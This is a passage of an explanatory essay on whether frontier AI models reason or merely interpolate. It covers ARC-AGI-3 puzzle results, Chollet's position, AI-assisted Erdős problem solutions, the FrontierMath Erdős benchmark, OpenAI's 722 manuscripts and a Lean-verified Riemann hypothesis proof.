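A sceptic can accept all these scores and argue that the models are still interpolating, but between training examples that are now closer together. ARC-AGI-3's format became public before Anthropic finished developing Opus 5. Developers can make thousands of similar games, let a model practise on them and reward it for exploring well. A hidden test game would then closely resemble some of the games the model had trained on. The Decoder considers such training plausible for Opus 5 but has no evidence that it happened.

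The best evidence for this reading comes from Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 there too, but by far less than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 output the hidden rules before making a move. Reasoning about the game could not have revealed them at that point, so it must have recognised the type of game. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning says that training on a particular genre would produce this pattern.

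Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that a conventional puzzle doesn't test novelty and that one bad result may be a fluke. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later agreed that the gains went beyond one genre, though he still thought they were much smaller than the gains on ARC-AGI-3.

Practice games could cover every mechanic many times and still miss most combinations. Suppose there are 100 possible mechanics, such as "walls reflect you" or "keys combine", and each game uses four of them, which allows about 3.9 million combinations. Training on 10,000 random games would include each mechanic about 400 times and each pair about 12 times, but only about 0.25% of the full combinations. For a new game, there would be on average about one practice game that shared three of its four mechanics. The sceptic can call that game a close relative,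 but copying its solution would often fail because the fourth mechanic may change the right move completely, much as changing one input flips the answer in exclusive or. The model would then have to work out a solution by combining the four familiar mechanics.

Chollet's textbook proposes the "kaleidoscope hypothesis", that everything we experience is a recombination of a fairly small number of parts. On this account, intelligence consists of extracting the parts and recombining them on the fly. By this standard, a system that recombines familiar mechanics to play a new game is acting intelligently, and is doing what he says base models cannot do at all.

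Heavy practice is also compatible with real synthesis. Practice on thousands of games might produce a general skill at working out games, just as training on enough functions gave small transformers a general way of fitting new ones. Witness suggests that in July 2026 any such skill did not extend very far beyond small puzzle games.

### Chollet's latest position

Chollet's fullest recent statement of his view is in the competition report of January 2026. He and his co-authors credit reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve problems without prior knowledge of them, and say they can adapt to tasks somewhat removed from what they know. But they maintain that knowledge limits the models in a way it does not limit people. They also repeat his test for AGI, which is met when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI.

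In a July 2026 reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet accepted general-purpose memory settings as fair, so long as testers report the settings and the cost, but ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark. He was also an early reviewer of the ARC Prize Foundation's September analysis, which describes Astra as "meaningful progress towards generalization", though he did not make that statement in his own name. In October, Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* reprinted a much harsher remark about language models, but it dates from a podcast recorded before o3.

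The January report came before Astra, and he doesn't seem to have said publicly whether the September results change his view that knowledge limits reasoning models.

### How to tell the readings apart

Deceptive games would distinguish the two readings better than more scores on the same benchmark, which should rise under either reading. A designer could make two versions of a game with the same rules, one that looks unfamiliar and one that looks like a famous game with different rules. If models rely on the closest known game, they should play the second version much worse and keep making moves that suit the famous game. If they work out the rules from what they observe, they should correct themselves after the first few surprises. People could play both versions for comparison.

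Researchers could also stop a game halfway, change one rule in the model's notes, and see whether its next moves follow the changed rule. This would show whether the model follows its notes as instructions or whether the notes only comment on moves it chooses some other way.

The most informative experiment requires control over the training data, so in practice a developer would have to run it. The developer would train a model on generated games with recorded mechanics, leave out chosen combinations of those mechanics, and then test the model on games that use them. For each new game, the developer would know how many mechanics it shared with the closest training game and the length of the shortest program that describes its rules. If failures depended mostly on the distance to the closest training game, coverage would be the better explanation. If they depended mostly on program length,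 regardless of distance, the model would be composing, and the reverse of Chollet's rule about familiarity and complexity would hold.

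## New results in mathematics

A sceptic can explain a model's success at a puzzle game by supposing that the developer trained it on similar games. That explanation is weaker for an open problem in mathematics, because nobody has written down a solution for the model to copy. But the training text may contain nearly everything else a proof needs, including the standard techniques and a partial result close to the full one. The value of an AI proof as evidence about interpolation therefore depends on how much the model added to what mathematicians had already published.

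### Answers that already existed

Many of the test cases come from Paul Erdős (1913–1996), who posed more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports Bloom's reply that "open" on his site only meant he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding published papers that he had missed.

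The next month the company Harmonic announced that its model Aristotle had solved problem 124. This time the model wrote a proof, and a proof checker accepted it. But Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) quotes Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, explaining that Erdős had discussed the problem in three papers and left out an important condition in two of them. Without that condition, the answer follows from a known theorem. So a model can prove something listed as open without going far beyond the literature.

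### Known methods in a new place

Other solutions apply known techniques where nobody had tried them. The Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported in 2025 that GPT-5 had solved an open problem in algebraic geometry without human help. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, published before any peer review, the model used techniques from a different part of the field instead of the usual ones. A method that relied on the most similar published problems would presumably have suggested the usual techniques. Chollet could answer that a technique is a vector program and the problem was a new input to it, but the model still had to pick the right program.

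In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) say that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. Problem 1196 is harder to classify.

### Problem 1196

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no number in it divides another. For example, {6, 10, 15} is primitive, but {2, 3, 6} isn't. Erdős measured the size of a primitive set A by the sum

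f(A) = Σ 1 / (a log a), with a running over the numbers in A.

In 1966 he and two colleagues conjectured that if every number in A is at least x, then f(A) is at most 1 plus an error that vanishes as x grows. The best bound anyone had proved was about 1.399, by Jared Lichtman of Stanford. In 2026 Liam Price, an amateur, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, which produced a proof that

f(A) ≤ 1 + O(1 / log x),

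where the last term is at most a constant times 1 / log x.

Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, develop the idea behind the proof. Price, Lichtman and Tao are among the authors. They start from a number n and repeatedly divide by a random power of a prime. If q is a power of the prime p, the probability of dividing by q is log p / log n. Starting from 12, the first step looks like this:

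| Divide by | Next number | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | log 2 / log 12 = 0.28 |
| 4 | 3 | log 2 / log 12 = 0.28 |
| 3 | 4 | log 3 / log 12 = 0.44 |

The probabilities add up to 1 because 2 × 2 × 3 = 12, so log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12.

The smaller of any two numbers in such a chain divides the larger, so a chain can pass through at most one member of a primitive set. Suppose water runs down all the chains at once, with an amount 1 / (a log a) passing through each number a. The total that crosses from x or above to below x is at most 1 + O(1 / log x), and the leaks along the way add up to O(1 / log x). No water passes through two members of A, so f(A), the sum of the amounts at its members, is at most that total plus the leaks, which gives the bound.

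The parts of this argument are old. The identity for log n is basic, and Alexeev and colleagues relate their use of chains to a paper from 1966. They say that, in hindsight, much of the earlier work on primitive sets also used a chain, but one that always divides by the largest prime factor, so 12 leads to 4, then 2, then 1. The new method makes the choice random. Staying close to the old chain would probably have failed, because that chain also applies to a looser kind of set, for which the conjectured bound is wrong by a factor of about 1.78.

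Specialists call the step new. Alexeev and colleagues write that the literature seems to have overlooked the method since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935. According to Physics World, Lichtman, whose bound the argument improved, called it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the most elegant proofs. Tao was more reserved in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, saying the problem was "maybe easier than expected" and that people seemed to have had a mental block. Both judgements can be right, since experts can miss a short step for decades.

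GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proof in an autonomous run, and a similar run proved another conjecture from 1966. People saw how to use the method more widely. For example, they contributed the downward chain and suggested two of the lemmas for a shorter proof of a theorem Lichtman had already proved. They also wrote and reviewed the final proofs. Math Inc. translated a version of the main proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

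### A fixed set of open problems

We can't learn how often models fail from stories like this one, because companies seldom announce the problems a model couldn't solve. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore drew up a fixed list of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose conjectures whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours, and had to write a proof or disproof in Lean without human help.

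A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Requiring proofs in Lean may hide some of the models' ability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more:

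| Problem | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. The set 3, 5, 6, 7 also works, and its largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets whose largest number was about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that the largest number can be below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

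The two disproofs are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model follows its training text. Erdős believed the conjecture in problem 1. In problem 74, which is about colouring infinite graphs, he and his colleagues suspected the opposite of what Astra proved. Most of what a model could have read about either problem probably favoured the wrong answer. Bloom's first impression is that the six solutions to problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, which one memorised proof would not explain.

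### Many attempts and a strict checker

A model doesn't need to have good ideas often if something else can pick them out. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.001 and 1,000 attempts, this is 63%. But someone then has to find the correct proof among about 999 wrong ones. Suppose a referee accepts every correct proof and also, by mistake, 1% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted proofs that are correct is then

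0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01), or about 9%.

If a checker never accepts a wrong proof, every proof it accepts is correct. Lean nearly meets this standard, so a source that is usually wrong can still yield reliable results. But a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The proof for Problem 124, for example, was valid but answered an easier question than the one people cared about.

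The checker adds no ideas. If a proof is 1,000 tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, choosing tokens at random would produce it about once in 10^4,699 attempts. The same proof can be written in many ways, but far too few to make random success likely. Even a success rate of one in a thousand would mean that training had led the model to a tiny and very unusual part of the space of possible texts. Astra's rate on problems 74 and 126 was far higher, though in each attempt the model could run code and test its ideas for hours, which is a form of test-time adaptation.

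More attempts help only if the model has some chance of solving the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom made 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems, and none succeeded.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, mostly the work of an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they cover 372 groups of results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

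Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs by late November. The rest are still claims unless specialists have checked each one. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most to be correct or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures on Bloom's list had solutions, many of them from this release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

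Several mathematicians suspect that the model also came up with some of the questions, because they were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. It would matter if true, because Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their own test measures only the ability to solve problems. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it "often much more difficult" to discover the key lemmas than to prove them.

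### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, have real part 1/2. These zeros are closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code but no readable proof.

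A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted it. Sutherland's own checks also cover a generalised version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

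The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, had not decided by December whether to award the prize. In *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026), James Maynard of Oxford says that nobody fully understands the proof yet. We can therefore be much surer that the theorem is true than that its proof contains a new idea. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. That suggests the proof recombines existing work on a huge scale, though it could also contain new ideas.

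Claude's part is also hard to separate from Alpöge's. He guided the work for months and says Claude was far ahead of him near the end. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) describes one choice he credits to Claude, the length of a chain of constructions called theta lifts.

One of OpenAI's October manuscripts claims that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis implies this, so if the certification of its proof is sound, the claim is true whether or not OpenAI's argument is correct.

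In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. The claim has not been formally recognized, although many people consider it credible, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who were working on the same problem, allege that OpenAI used their unpublished ideas, which OpenAI denies. The dispute shows that the ideas for solving an open problem can already exist outside the published literature. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced their own proof for a variation of the problem, but it also remains a claim.

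### Recombination by people and by models

Human mathematicians also build mostly on known methods. Adamczewski and Bloom say that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that a small change everyone had missed may solve even a famous problem. Tao, whom they cite, accepts that recombining known techniques can be real research. So it is unfair to dismiss an AI proof merely because its parts are familiar. But this doesn't show that models can do what the most original mathematicians do, such as inventing a concept that reorganises a field.

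Bloom's judgements of AI results in mathematics have varied with the case. He called the GPT-5 claims of October 2025 "a dramatic misinterpretation", but less than a year later he and Adamczewski described the AI solutions to three famous Erdős problems (90, 146 and 183) as a "watershed moment" for AI in mathematical research.

The verified proofs rule out any version of the interpolation view in which a model can solve a problem only if its training text contains a solution to that problem or a close variant. Chollet's claim that success depends on familiarity can still be true, but only if familiarity with the techniques is enough. The results don't test his sixth claim, which is about base models, because they came from models that reason at length, often with tools or human guidance.

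The proofs don't show how a model finds the step that people missed. It might try known techniques until one works, or it might have a more general sense of what a problem needs. A developer could investigate this with problem 1196 by training two models without the 2026 solution, one also without any papers on random chains and the other without an equal amount of unrelated mathematics. If only the first model failed, the new idea probably depended on those papers. If both succeeded, the first would have had to come up with the chains itself.
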